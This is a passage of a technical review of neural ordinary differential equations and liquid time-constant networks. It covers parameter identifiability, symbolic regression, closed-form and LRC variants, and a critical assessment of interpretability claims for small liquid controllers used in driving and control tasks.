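If only X₁ is visible, the data determine a + d and ad − bc but none of the four parameters separately. For example, X₁ follows the same equation when a = 1, d = 3 and bc = 1 as when a = 2, d = 2 and bc = 2. The two known quantities are enough to compute the eigenvalues, which are about −0.6 and −3.4 in both cases. A researcher can therefore learn how fast this linear system decays, but not how its parts are connected.

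Adding known science to the model does not always make it possible to recover the unknown function from data. Suppose a substance X decays at an unknown rate d and promotes its own production through an unknown function f, so that dX/dt = f(X) − d·X. Raising d by 1 and adding X to f(X) leaves the dynamics unchanged, so a neural network trained to represent f need not resemble the real production law. Loman and colleagues also give a case where prior knowledge is enough. Two variables promote each other and decay at the same unknown rate, and only one of the two production laws is unknown. Observing a single variable can then determine both the unknown law and the decay rate.

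In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) trained networks on one simulated trajectory of a damped oscillator, with 1,250 measurements of each variable. A conventional neural ODE with 1,362 weights reproduced that trajectory with errors of 7% and 8% in the two variables, but it distorted the vector field. From a new starting point, it oscillated too fast, with errors of about 12% and 14%. A network with 32 weights, chosen partly for how well the data constrained each weight, had errors below 1% on the training trajectory and about 4% on the new one.

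The result does not isolate the effect of size, because the two models were also trained differently, and the large one fitted worse even on its own training data. A second experiment was a cleaner comparison because it kept the network and the amount of data the same. Taking measurements from two starting points instead of one reduced the widest confidence interval for any weight from 881% to 278%.

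Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026) reached a similar view of coverage in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*. They simulated a pole hinged to a cart and trained neural ODEs on a limited range of starting angles and speeds. Some starting points outside that range also gave accurate forecasts, mostly those that lay on the same trajectories as the training data. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026), which presents a general-purpose method for inferring such equations, aims for a useful field only in the regions that trajectories have visited. Fixed points found elsewhere in a learned field are extrapolations. Where the true equilibria are already known, *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) builds them into the network's parameters, so that training does not have to find them.

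### From a trained network to an equation

A vector field stored in thousands of weights is hard to read even when it is accurate. Symbolic regression searches combinations of variables and operations for a short formula that reproduces given values. Ioannou and colleagues applied it to a three-equation model of bacteria adapting to a change in nutrients. They trained a neural ODE on 10% of a simulation, used it to generate the rest, and ran the search on its output. The search recovered two of the equations. The table gives its results for the other, in which φ and ψ are state variables and λ is a quantity computed from them.

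| Data given to the search | Formula found |
|---|---|
| (True equation) | 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ |
| Simulation without noise | 2.076 − 3.77φ − λ − λψ |
| Simulation with 5% noise | 1.410 − λ |
| Neural ODE trained without noise | 2.024 − 3.54φ − λ − ψ |
| Neural ODE trained with 5% noise | 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ |

The neural ODE filtered out much of the noise. When the search worked directly on the noisy simulation, it recovered only one of the three equations. But the neural ODE also lost the weakest term, λψ, which averages only 0.045, and the search compensated by lowering the constant from 2.079 to 2.006. The resulting formula fits well but leaves out an interaction that a biologist might care about. The search also depended on the researchers' prior knowledge, because they supplied λ as a ready-made input. Given only the three state variables, it recovered just one of the three equations,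 even from noise-free data.

Terms that resemble each other cause a different problem. *Adaptive tumor growth forecasting via neural & universal ODEs* (2025) reports formulas for the growth of a tumour's volume V. For the first subject, the formula is

dV/dt ≈ −7.88 V log(1200/V) + 11.1 V (1 − V/1200)

It combines two standard growth laws, the Gompertz law and the logistic law, with opposite signs. Across the first six subjects, the Gompertz coefficient ranges from −3.7 to −8.6 and the logistic one from 7.0 to 11.7, but their sum stays between 2.5 and 3.3. This is probably because log(K/V) and 1 − V/K are almost equal when V is close to the maximum K, so measurements there determine little more than the sum of the coefficients. The separate coefficients should not be interpreted biologically. Taken literally, the first formula, for example, makes any tumour with a volume below about 580 shrink.

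In both of these studies, the researchers could compare the result with established equations. *Discovering How Ice Crystals Grow Using Neural ODE's and Symbolic Regression* (2025) instead used 290 measured series of crystal masses to look for an unknown growth function. The search returned a range of candidate formulas that trade accuracy against simplicity, and the researcher has to choose among them.

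Stronger guarantees require both experiments that disturb the system and a restricted form for the field. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* (2025) uses the field Aσ(Bx) − Dx, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and −Dx is a leak term. If the interventions are varied enough, and A and B meet some technical conditions, the long-run distributions of the state determine A, B and D up to the order and sign of the hidden units. Liquid time-constant networks also restrict the field. They return to the leaky neuron but let its time constant depend on the input.

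## Liquid time-constant networks

A leaky neuron with a fixed time constant τ, dx/dt = −x/τ + S, reacts to every input at the same pace. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction by setting the incoming signal S to f · (A − x), where f is the output of a small neural network that takes the current state x and the input, and A is a constant learned in training.

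The form comes from models of biological synapses. An open channel pulls the cell's voltage towards a particular value, the reversal potential, and pulls harder the further away the voltage is. A plays the part of the reversal potential, and f says how far the channel is open. Collecting the terms in x gives the liquid equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

### One signal for speed and target

While f stays constant, this is the leaky neuron again with a stronger leak. The factor in front of x is 1/τ + f, and the effective time constant is its reciprocal:

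τ_eff = 1/(1/τ + f) = τ/(1 + τf)

The state stops changing when the two terms cancel, at x* = τfA/(1 + τf). *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitoring, describes f as gating both the decay rate and the steady-state target. A neuron with τ = 4 and A = 2 behaves as follows.

| f | Effective time constant | Resting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

This neuron's activity rises quickly and falls slowly. When f jumps from 0 to 1, the activity moves 63% of the way to 1.6 in 0.8 time units. When f drops back to 0, the activity takes 4 time units to fall by 63%.

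With a single synapse, f sets speed and target together, so a time constant of 0.8 always comes with a target of 1.6. With several synapses, speed and target can vary more independently, because each synapse has its own f and A. Suppose one synapse pulls towards 2 and another towards −2, each with f = 0.5. The time constant is again 0.8, but the pulls cancel and the target is 0, so the neuron's activity quickly decays towards 0.

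The phrase "time constant" is accurate only while f stays constant, but in a recurrent network f changes with the state. Suppose the same neuron excites itself, with f = σ(2x − 3.1), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The neuron rests at x = 1, where f is 0.25 and the formula gives a time constant of 2. Linearising around that point gives a velocity slope of −(1/τ + f) + f′ · (A − x) = −0.5 + 0.375 = −0.125, where f′ is the slope of f. A small displacement therefore takes 8 time units to shrink by 63%, so the formula's time constant underestimates the neuron's memory by a factor of four.

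### What the bounds guarantee

Hasani and colleagues prove that both the effective time constant and the state stay within fixed limits. The proofs assume that f is a sigmoid multiplied by a positive weight W. Then

τ/(1 + τW) ≤ τ_eff ≤ τ

min(0, A_min) ≤ x ≤ max(0, A_max)

where A_min and A_max are the smallest and largest values of A among the neuron's synapses. For the neuron in the table, with W = 1, the time constant stays between 0.8 and 4 and the state between 0 and 2, however strong the input becomes. The older recurrent networks lack this protection against large inputs, because their equation adds the external input directly and a growing input pushes the state up without limit.

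The bounds assume that the neuron starts within them and that f is never negative. A neuron that starts at 5 takes some time to fall below 2. The paper also allows other choices for f, including tanh, which can be negative. With f = −1, the neuron in the table follows dx/dt = 0.75x − 2, and if it starts at 0, x decreases without limit.

Even where the bounds hold, the network may cycle forever within its range, settle into one of several resting states or react sharply to a small change in the input. The upper limit on the effective time constant does not limit memory either. The self-exciting neuron took 8 time units to recover although τ was 4. Long memories are still hard to train. Hasani and colleagues report that the training signal fades over long sequences, as in other recurrent networks, and do not recommend their model as the obvious choice for such tasks.

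### Expressive power as the length of a curve

Funahashi and Nakamura's approximation theorem for ordinary continuous-time recurrent networks has a counterpart for liquid networks, so such theorems cannot show that liquid networks are more expressive. Hasani and colleagues instead compared the networks by trajectory length, a measure that other researchers had devised for feed-forward networks.

They gave the networks random weights and a simple input, a point moving once around a circle. They then projected the networks' activity onto its first two principal components, which held over 80% of the variance on average, and measured the length of the resulting curve:

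length = ∫ |dz/dt| dt

where z is the projected state. Liquid networks mostly produced longer and more tangled curves than neural ODEs and ordinary recurrent networks built from the same f. The exceptions were networks of several layers with ReLU or hard-tanh units, which are made of straight-line pieces. The paper also derives lower bounds on the expected length, and these grow exponentially with the number of layers times the number of solver steps per input. With hard-tanh units, the solver took about 81 steps per input for the liquid network, 4 for the ordinary recurrent network and 0.6 for the neural ODE.

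Curve length is a doubtful measure of what a network can compute. Multiplying all activity by ten makes the curve ten times as long, yet a readout with weights a tenth of the size gives the same outputs. Results for random weights are weak evidence about trained networks, and a network with a higher lower bound on length does not necessarily have a longer curve. The bound also depends on the number of solver steps. A solver takes more steps when an equation is harder to solve, so the bound partly counts numerical difficulty as expressive power.

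The task results do not follow the ranking closely either. The liquid network had the best average score on four of seven time-series datasets. Its lead was large on road traffic, with a squared error of 0.099 against 0.169 for an LSTM, but negligible on detecting whether a room was occupied, with 94.63% against 94.54% for the next-best model. On one activity-recognition dataset, the neural ODE, which took the fewest solver steps in the circle test, came first with 97.3%, and the liquid network came last with 95.7%.

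### A solver that cannot overshoot

A strong input shortens some neurons' time constants while others stay long, which makes the equation stiff. Hasani and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver. It computes f from the state at the start of a step, but wherever else x appears in the equation it uses the value at the end of the step. Solving for that value gives

x_new = (x + Δ f A) / (1 + Δ (1/τ + f))

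where Δ is the step length. They call this the fused solver, because it combines the ordinary Euler method with a more stable variant. When f is positive, the new state is a weighted average of the old state, A and 0, so no step is long enough to carry it out of its range. Take the neuron from the table with f = 1, starting at 0. A fused step of 4 gives 1.33, where the exact value is 1.59. Euler's method with the same step goes to 8 and then to −24.

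A stable solver can still be inaccurate. A single fused step of size 1 takes the neuron to 0.89 instead of 1.14, and six steps of size one-sixth take it to 1.09. Training can adapt the weights to such errors, so a trained liquid network, like a neural ODE, needs to be checked with a finer solver. Hasani and colleagues compute the gradient by storing every solver step instead of using the adjoint method. This takes more memory but keeps the backward pass accurate.

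### The closed-form network of 2022

Six solver steps for every input make a network slow. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, looked for a formula that gives x(t) directly. Their derivation covers a single neuron with one input and no connection to itself, and it begins by adding a term, A/τ, to the liquid equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + (1/τ + f) A

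The altered equation has the exact solution

x(t) = A + (x(0) − A) · exp(−t/τ − ∫₀ᵗ f ds)

The integral runs over the whole history of the input. To avoid it, they replace it with f · t, computed from the present input I alone, and add a correcting factor f(−I):

x(t) ≈ A + (x(0) − A) · e^(−(1/τ + f(I)) t) · f(−I)

The added term matters because it makes the neuron always come to rest at A. The signal f still affects how fast the neuron gets there, but no longer where it settles. When f is close to 0, the neuron in the table should stay near 0, but the formula takes it to 2. The paper acknowledges that the change may look profound and reports that its effect in experiments was marginal.

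The abstract calls the approximation "tightly bounded". The error, measured against the altered equation, is at most |x(0) − A| · e^(−t/τ). It decays with time, but early on it can be as large as the distance between the starting state and A. "Tight" means that some inputs bring the error arbitrarily close to this limit, such as an input that stays very low and jumps just before time t, not that the approximation is close. If f is a plain sigmoid and the input is 0, the formula gives the neuron's state at time zero as 1, although the actual state is 0.

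Hasani and colleagues provided better support by testing the formula directly against a liquid network of 19 neurons and 253 synapses, already trained to steer a car. They put the network's parameters into the formula, and the resulting values for the output neuron matched the original's with a mean squared error of 0.006. The formula can therefore work well in a trained network, though this test covered only one network and one output.

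The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, departs further from the equation. A sigmoid replaces the exponential, because the exponential made training signals vanish, and two neural networks, g and h, replace the constants:

x(t) = σ(−f t) · g + (1 − σ(−f t)) · h

The networks f, g and h all take the old state and the new input as input, and they share their first layers. The time t can come from the data's time stamps, so irregular measurements need no special treatment. If f is positive, the output moves from an even mixture of g and h towards h as t grows.

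The CfC's formula is no longer the solution of a differential equation. A differential equation leaves the state unchanged over zero time, but at t = 0 the CfC's gate is one half whatever f is, so its output is the average of g and h, which need not equal the old state. Two updates of one time unit each also need not give the same result as one update of two units. The CfC is best understood as a gated recurrent network, related to the LSTM, that takes time as an extra input. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) similarly treats f as an adaptive gate rather than a time constant in networks with regular time steps.

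The change makes the network much faster than networks that need a solver. The table shows how well four models from the 2022 paper recognise human activities, predict the motion of a simulated walker and classify handwritten digits presented as irregular sequences. The figures in brackets are minutes per training epoch, which is one pass through the training data. GRU-D is an older gated network whose memory decays between measurements.

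| Model | Activities (accuracy) | Walker (squared error) | Digits (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN, with a solver | 82.9% (3.15) | 1.904 (0.79) | 72.4% (14.57) |
| GRU-D, no solver | 80.6% (0.15) | 1.090 (0.11) | 95.4% (3.42) |
| CfC | 84.9% (0.08) | 0.643 (0.08) | 95.4% (3.62) |
| CfC with an added gated memory | 86.0% (0.13) | 0.617 (0.34) | 98.1% (5.50) |

The paper claims speed-ups of one to five orders of magnitude, but only over models that use a solver. Compared with GRU-D, the plain CfC was up to twice as fast on two tasks but slightly slower on the digits, where it was also no more accurate.

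On the walker, the original liquid network had an error of 0.662 and took 0.78 minutes, so the CfC matched it in about a tenth of the time. The activity results omit the original network, but it scored 88.2% in the 2020 paper on what appears to be the same benchmark, since both papers cite the same figures for competing models. The best CfC variant scored 87.0%. It was the version closest to the original formula and kept the exponential. The approximation may therefore reduce accuracy, although the two papers trained their models separately.

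### Making the capacitance liquid too

Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu (2024), in *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks*, kept the differential equation and tried to make it easier to solve. In electrical terms, a liquid neuron is a capacitor that leaks through a resistor. The signal f varies the resistance, and the capacitance stays fixed. Their network, the LRC, lets both vary:

dx/dt = ε · (−σ(F) x + tanh(U) e)

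F adds up the strengths of the open synapses and the leak. U is a similar sum in which each synapse also carries the sign and size of its target. The neuron's resting potential is e. The sigmoid and tanh cap the two sums, much as real channels saturate. The new factor ε is the reciprocal of the capacitance. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state and the input through its own learned weights.

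Because ε multiplies the whole right-hand side, it slows the neuron down without moving its target, which a single synapse in the liquid equation cannot do. For given values of F, U and ε, the target is tanh(U) e/σ(F) and the time constant is 1/(ε σ(F)). For the liquid neuron in the first table at f = 1, multiplying the right-hand side by ¼ would lengthen the time constant from 0.8 to 3.2 and leave the target at 1.6.

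The caps also explain why the LRC can do with a crude solver. One Euler step of length 1 gives

x_new = (1 − ε σ(F)) x + ε tanh(U) e

The factor multiplying the old state lies between 0 and 1, so the state cannot oscillate with growing amplitude. In an uncapped liquid network this factor is 1 − F, which falls below −1 once F exceeds 2. Farsang and colleagues found that liquid networks failed to train with one Euler step per input, while LRCs trained well. With one step per input, the LRC becomes a gated recurrent unit in which σ(F) acts as an inverted LSTM forget gate, so a larger σ(F) keeps less of the old state.

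On a steering task, the better of two LRC versions reached a validation loss of about 0.15, against 0.22 for a liquid network with six solver steps, and took 4 minutes per epoch instead of 10. Its measured Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in input and state, was also lower, at 0.0043 against 0.0090. Farsang and colleagues consider this lower sensitivity an advantage for robustness and interpretability. Four years earlier, researchers had argued for liquid networks partly because their state moved strongly in response to a simple input.

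The theoretical support for the smoother behaviour is weaker than the measured evidence. The paper proves that for any network with capped sums and fixed capacitance, some LRC has a smaller Lipschitz constant. This is unsurprising, since ε can shrink every velocity, and it does not show that training will find such an LRC. The best LRC version narrowly beat an LSTM, an ordinary gated network, by 84.2% to 82.9% on recognising activities, 91.7% to 91.2% on scrambled digit images, and 87.0% to 86.6% on film reviews. The difference on film reviews is within the variation between runs.

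To find out which feature matters, Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, built networks in which only the capacitance is liquid. They also varied whether each synapse has its own activation curve or all synapses leaving a neuron share one. They tested readability on driving, so this report covers those tests with the other driving experiments.

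To handle long sequences, Farsang and Grosu, in *Scaling Up Liquid-Resistance Liquid-Capacitance Networks for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, force the Jacobian of the state update to be diagonal, so that each neuron's next value depends on its own previous value and the input but not on the other neurons' previous values. A computer can then process the whole sequence in parallel. They report no loss of performance compared with the original version. The restriction should also make the dynamics of a single layer easier to analyse, because the Jacobian's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and activity cannot grow by passing along a chain of neurons within the layer.

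### Exact solutions and looser uses of the name

The original liquid equation has a simple exact solution whenever f is constant:

x(t) = x* + (x(0) − x*) · e^(−t/τ_eff)

If the input changes only at certain moments and the neuron receives no recurrent connections, one can apply this formula to each interval in turn. The formula keeps the target's dependence on f, which the 2022 derivation dropped. Recurrent connections make the problem harder because f then changes continuously with the state. Razzaq and colleagues report that Cantini and colleagues have since given an exact closed form for liquid networks, which a recursive algorithm computes to arbitrary precision. With such a method, an approximation would no longer be the only alternative to a numerical solver, so the reasons to use CfCs would be their speed and accuracy.

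Other models use only part of the equation. Liquid-S4 combines it with a state-space layer, whose state follows a linear rule that computers can evaluate in parallel. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and recurrent networks, describes Liquid-S4's state as a linearised version of the liquid one, with simpler dynamics.

The connection is less clear for Liquid AI's language models. Razzaq and colleagues call its LFM2 family, which ranges from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, "liquid-inspired", but that description does not establish that any layer obeys the liquid equation. To count as liquid in the 2020 sense, a layer would need a state that leaks, with one learned signal controlling both the speed of the leak and the value the state moves towards. Without evidence of such a layer, the bounds on liquid neurons and the findings about small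 liquid circuits cannot be assumed to hold for LFM2.

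## How readable liquid networks are in driving and control

The claim that people can understand these networks neuron by neuron is older than the liquid equation. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) trained a reflex circuit from the worm *C. elegans* to control simple machines and called the activity of its neurons auditable. The same group later made similar claims about liquid networks that steer cars.

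The claim that liquid networks are interpretable depends on a broad definition. In *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) uses "interpretable" and "auditable" interchangeably and takes both to include robustness, fairness and trust. By this definition, a controller that withstands noise counts as more interpretable even if nobody can explain how it works. Some later studies report resistance to noise as evidence of interpretability.

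### A worm's reflex balances a pole

*C. elegans* moves forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. Touch-sensitive neurons pass the signal through intermediate neurons to two command neurons, AVA, which drives backward movement, and AVB, which drives forward movement. The more active of the two determines which way the worm moves.

Lechner and colleagues kept the wiring of this circuit but retrained its neurons and synapses. The neurons behave much as in the liquid equation, with chemical synapses that pull the voltage towards 0 mV if excitatory or −90 mV if inhibitory. They trained the circuit by random search, changing the parameters at random and keeping a change if the controller did better in simulation.

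In one task, the inverted pendulum, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. Two sensory neurons represent the pole's angle, PLM for rightward lean and AVM for leftward lean, and two more represent the cart's position. A sensory neuron's voltage rises from −70 mV at zero to −20 mV at the largest expected value, so a pole leaning right at half the maximum angle puts PLM at −45 mV and leaves AVM at −70 mV. The output neurons' voltages are converted to forces on the same scale. If FWD is at −45 mV and REV at −60 mV, they produce 50% of full force to the right and 20% to the left, and the cart receives the difference, 30% to the right.

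From the neurons' activity during a successful run, Lechner and colleagues identified two competing chains.

| Job | Pole falling left | Pole falling right |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the lean | AVM | PLM |
| Relay the signal | AVD | PVC |
| Command | AVA | AVB |
| Move the cart | REV | FWD |

AVA and AVB oppose each other, which keeps the pole in the middle. A ninth neuron, DVA, couples the two chains. PVC follows fast fluctuations, while the motor neurons change more slowly.

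This account is a picture on the four-grade scale because it rests on reading plots of activity. It also leaves out ALM and PVD, the two neurons that sense the cart's position, although the circuit received a bonus for staying near the centre. Part of the competition may come from the wiring, which already contained two opposed pathways before the researchers assigned one to each direction of lean. But the wiring does not determine everything, since AVA and AVB were not fully opposed when the researchers trained the circuit to rock an underpowered car up a hill.

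Two simple experiments would give stronger evidence. If the account is right, silencing AVA should let the pole fall to the left but not to the right. Running the circuit with random parameters would show how much of the competition exists before training.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The worm circuit has only four sensory neurons, too few for a camera image. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2020) borrowed the general layout of the worm's nervous system instead of a particular circuit. A neural circuit policy, or NCP, has four layers. Sensory neurons feed interneurons, which feed command neurons, which feed motor neurons. Each neuron connects to only some of the neurons in the next layer. The command neurons also connect to one another, which gives them memory.

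A convolutional network first reduces each camera frame to 32 features by sliding small filters across the image to detect visual patterns. The NCP then uses 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron to turn those features into a steering command. These 19 neurons follow the liquid equation, and 253 synapses connect them to one another and to the features.

The researchers compared this controller with a purely convolutional network and two 64-neuron networks, an LSTM and an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN). Synced (2020) reports that the networks made comparable errors on recorded drives, although the NCP's control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN. The LSTM did best on the recordings but no longer drove properly when the researchers disturbed its input on a real car. Accuracy on recorded drives is therefore a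 poor predictor of how a controller behaves when its steering determines what it sees next.

Two kinds of evidence supported the claim of readability, the first being a set of saliency maps. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that the networks attend to the kerbside and the horizon, and describes this as highly desirable and unique among AI systems. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), Farsang, Lechner and colleagues explain that the method used to make the maps, VisualBackprop, starts from the deepest convolutional layer and works back to the pixels, so it doesn't involve the 19 liquid neurons. A map can therefore show which parts of the image the convolutional layers respond to, but the liquid neurons may leave much of that input unused. They influence the map only indirectly, because they are trained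 together with the convolutional layers.

Driving also makes it hard to test what a network attends to, because the kerb, the lane and the horizon all shift together when the car turns, and a network could steer well by any of them. Liquid networks have also flown drones, which Farsang, Lechner and colleagues list alongside driving as a demonstration of interpretable control. Flying to a target allows a more direct test of whether a network tracks the relevant object, because researchers can move the target or change the scenery and see where the drone goes. This test would still change only the input, so it would not reveal which neurons do the tracking.

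The second kind of evidence came from individual neurons. The researchers recomputed each neuron's activity from recordings of the drives and coloured the car's route according to that activity, to show which neurons became active on left bends, right bends or straight stretches. They did the same with each neuron's time constant. Hasani concluded that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

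These coloured routes also show only where each neuron is active. A neuron that becomes active on left bends may cause the car to steer left, or it may only follow another neuron that does. Removing it would help distinguish the two. Hasani used such removals in his thesis to relate the dynamics of individual cells to accuracy, but he did so in LSTMs. The NCP and the LSTM also differ in their equations, wiring and number of neurons, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes the NCP's activity look simpler.

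### A readable condition for each neuron

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for finding what a neuron responds to, which a viewer can only guess from a coloured route. The researchers record a controller at work, then train a decision tree for each neuron to predict the neuron's activity from the state of the world, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. Each split in the tree compares one quantity with a threshold, so every path through the tree is a condition that a person can read, such as "angle below 0 and speed above 2".

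A robot in use may not know the exact state of the world, so a second classifier works in reverse, using a neuron's activity to pick the condition that probably holds.

Of these measures, the number of conditions per neuron and the mutual information gap are especially useful for comparing networks. The number of conditions per neuron should be small, since an earlier study found that the size of an explanation correlates strongly with human readers' response time and satisfaction. The mutual information gap measures whether each condition has its own neuron. It is the difference between the information that the best-matched and second-best neurons carry about a condition, divided by the condition's entropy, or total uncertainty. If the best neuron removes 0.8 bits of a one-bit uncertainty and the second-best removes 0.3, the gap is 0.5. A correction accounts for conditions that overlap.

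Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of small network, with similar numbers of neurons, on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged animal run, and driving in a simulator. The table gives results for the two harder tasks.

| Network | Running: gap | Running: conditions per neuron | Driving: gap | Driving: conditions per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.182 | 5.66 | 0.135 | 4.88 |
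| GRU (gated) | 0.183 | 5.78 | 0.161 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 5.62 | 0.195 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 6.00 | 0.159 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 5.94 | 0.139 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.216 | 3.94 | 0.390 | 4.12 |

The NCP has the largest gap on both tasks. Its lead on the running task is modest compared with the variation between the five training runs (0.042 for the NCP), and the driving scores include no measure of variation. The GRU needed slightly fewer conditions per neuron for driving.

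Some of the conditions are informative. In the running task, one neuron follows the gait cycle, and another peaks when a foot lands too early or the animal starts to flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. They also found that neurons in the other networks divide up the pendulum's states similarly, so this specialisation is not unique to liquid networks.

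The conditions are less reliable when inferred from the neurons. For the NCP, only 47% of the inferred threshold conditions were true of the actual state in the pendulum task, and 59% in the running task. The other networks did worse, with 24–30% in the pendulum task and 48–53% in the running task. An engineer who relied on these conditions during operation would often be misled.

This evidence has the same grade as a probe's because the tree also measures only an association, though it works in the opposite direction to an ordinary probe. In a controller, that association can be especially misleading because the network's commands help produce the states it encounters. A neuron may match the condition "car right of centre" because it detects that position or because it steers the car there.

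### LRC networks on the same road

Farsang and Grosu asked whether readable activity requires sparse wiring. They trained nine kinds of recurrent network to keep a car in its lane, all with 19 neurons connected all-to-all and the same design of convolutional front end. The nine included an LSTM, a CT-RNN, the original liquid network, a pair of LRCs, and a pair of networks with liquid capacitance only. In each pair, one network had synaptic activation (a separate curve for each synapse) and the other had neural activation (one shared curve per neuron).

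The networks learned from recordings of a human driver and then drove one kilometre in a simulator, in summer and in winter. The researchers correlated each neuron's activity with the network's steering output, which follows the shape of the road, and averaged the absolute correlations. LRCs with synaptic activation scored 0.645 in summer and 0.766 in winter, and LRCs with neural activation scored 0.652 and 0.693. Most of the other networks scored between 0.32 and 0.53.

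Farsang and Grosu state that the LRCs' correlations were more than 1.5 times as high as those of the other models. The scores of 0.666 in summer and 0.662 in winter, apparently from the original liquid network, do not fit this claim. If they are that network's scores, the high correlations come mainly from the input-dependent leak, which it and the LRCs both have, and the liquid capacitance adds little in summer.

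The case for synaptic activation is weaker and rests largely on the difference between the winter scores, 0.766 and 0.693. If the reported spreads of 0.24 and 0.29 describe variation between neurons, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, even if all 57 neurons in the three training runs count as independent. Synaptic activation also gives a person more to read, since a neuron with 19 outgoing connections has 19 activation curves instead of one.

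A larger problem is that the correlation score is higher when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose the steering command is the sum of n independent neurons that contribute equally. Each neuron then correlates with the command at 1/√n, which is 0.23 for 19 neurons. If all 19 simply copied the command, the score would be 1, but their activity would reveal nothing about how the network derives steering from the image. Wang and colleagues' mutual information gap, by contrast, is higher when neurons have different roles. A network can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, although both are called measures of interpretability.

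The researchers also examined saliency maps. In summer, the LSTM's maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, while the LRCs' maps concentrated on the road. To test robustness, the researchers used the structural similarity index to compare the maps before and after adding random noise to the camera images. This index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The LRCs' maps changed least across 1,600 pairs in each season.

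A stable map is not necessarily informative. A map that always highlighted the middle of the frame would score 1, and many of the maps that Leavitt and Morcos reviewed looked much the same even when the network's weights were random. The noise test changes the input rather than the inside of the network, so it does not count as an intervention under the four grades. The maps count as pictures, and the correlations count as simple probes at most.

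The LRCs achieved these scores without losing accuracy. Their validation losses were 0.139 and 0.142, compared with 0.145 for the LSTM, 0.181 for the original liquid network and 0.218 for the CT-RNN.

### Size, wiring, front end or equation?

The synapse comparison by Farsang and colleagues separates the effect of wiring from that of the equation better than the other studies do, at least for driving ability. They trained liquid networks and CT-RNNs with both the sparse four-layer wiring and all-to-all wiring, five times each. The second error column gives more weight to sharp bends.

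| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Error | Error weighted by bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| Liquid, all-to-all | 19 | 6,365 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 19 | 482 | 0.174 | 0.015 |
| CT-RNN, sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 0.163 | 0.012 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all | 64 | 8,320 | 0.219 | 0.018 |

With 64 neurons, sparse wiring reduced the CT-RNN's error by a quarter. The liquid network improved less, by about as much as its results varied between runs. With 19 neurons and the same sparse wiring, the two networks had nearly the same error, although the liquid network had almost four times as many parameters. The liquid network did better on sharp bends.

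Farsang and colleagues then ran 125 simulated drives per season. The all-to-all CT-RNN left the road in winter without noise, and in both seasons with moderate noise. None of the other networks crashed under these conditions, so either sparse wiring or the liquid equation alone was enough to keep the car on the road. The two all-to-all networks differ in size as well as in equation, so the equation alone may not explain the difference in their driving.

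The evidence on whether the equation affects readability comes mainly from Farsang and Grosu, who held size and wiring constant. Neurons followed the steering most closely in the networks with an input-dependent leak. But a neuron can score well on this measure by copying the steering, so the result does not establish that the equation makes a network's computation easier to understand.

The evidence on wiring is more mixed. Farsang and Grosu say the synapse comparison showed that sparsity enhances interpretability. In Wang and colleagues' study, the sparse NCP had much larger gaps than the CfC, which was not sparse. Wiring may not explain this difference, because the CfC also no longer follows the liquid equation. Separating the effects of the wiring and the equation would require scoring an all-to-all liquid network and a sparse GRU or LSTM with the same trees.

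Small size cannot explain the NCP's lead in that study, because the networks had similar numbers of neurons. Farsang and Grosu, however, report that networks became less interpretable when they added neurons to equalise the number of parameters, so they limited every network to 19 neurons. They suggest that a small network has to learn a more meaningful feature in each neuron. The correlation they measure would tend to fall anyway as the task is spread over more neurons, to 0.125 for 64 independent neurons.

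Everything the saliency maps show directly comes from the front end. But the front end cannot account for the NCP's larger gap in the running task, which does not use a camera. In the driving studies, each controller was trained together with its own front end, so a cleaner map may reflect different visual features rather than a more readable controller. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by training one front end, freezing it, and attaching each type of controller to it.

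Researchers can also test small networks exhaustively, an advantage that none of these scores measures. With 19 neurons, there are 19 ways to silence one and 171 ways to silence two. Researchers could rerun the same simulated drive after each change to see whether a neuron that appears to handle left bends is necessary for them.

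## Networks of coupled oscillators

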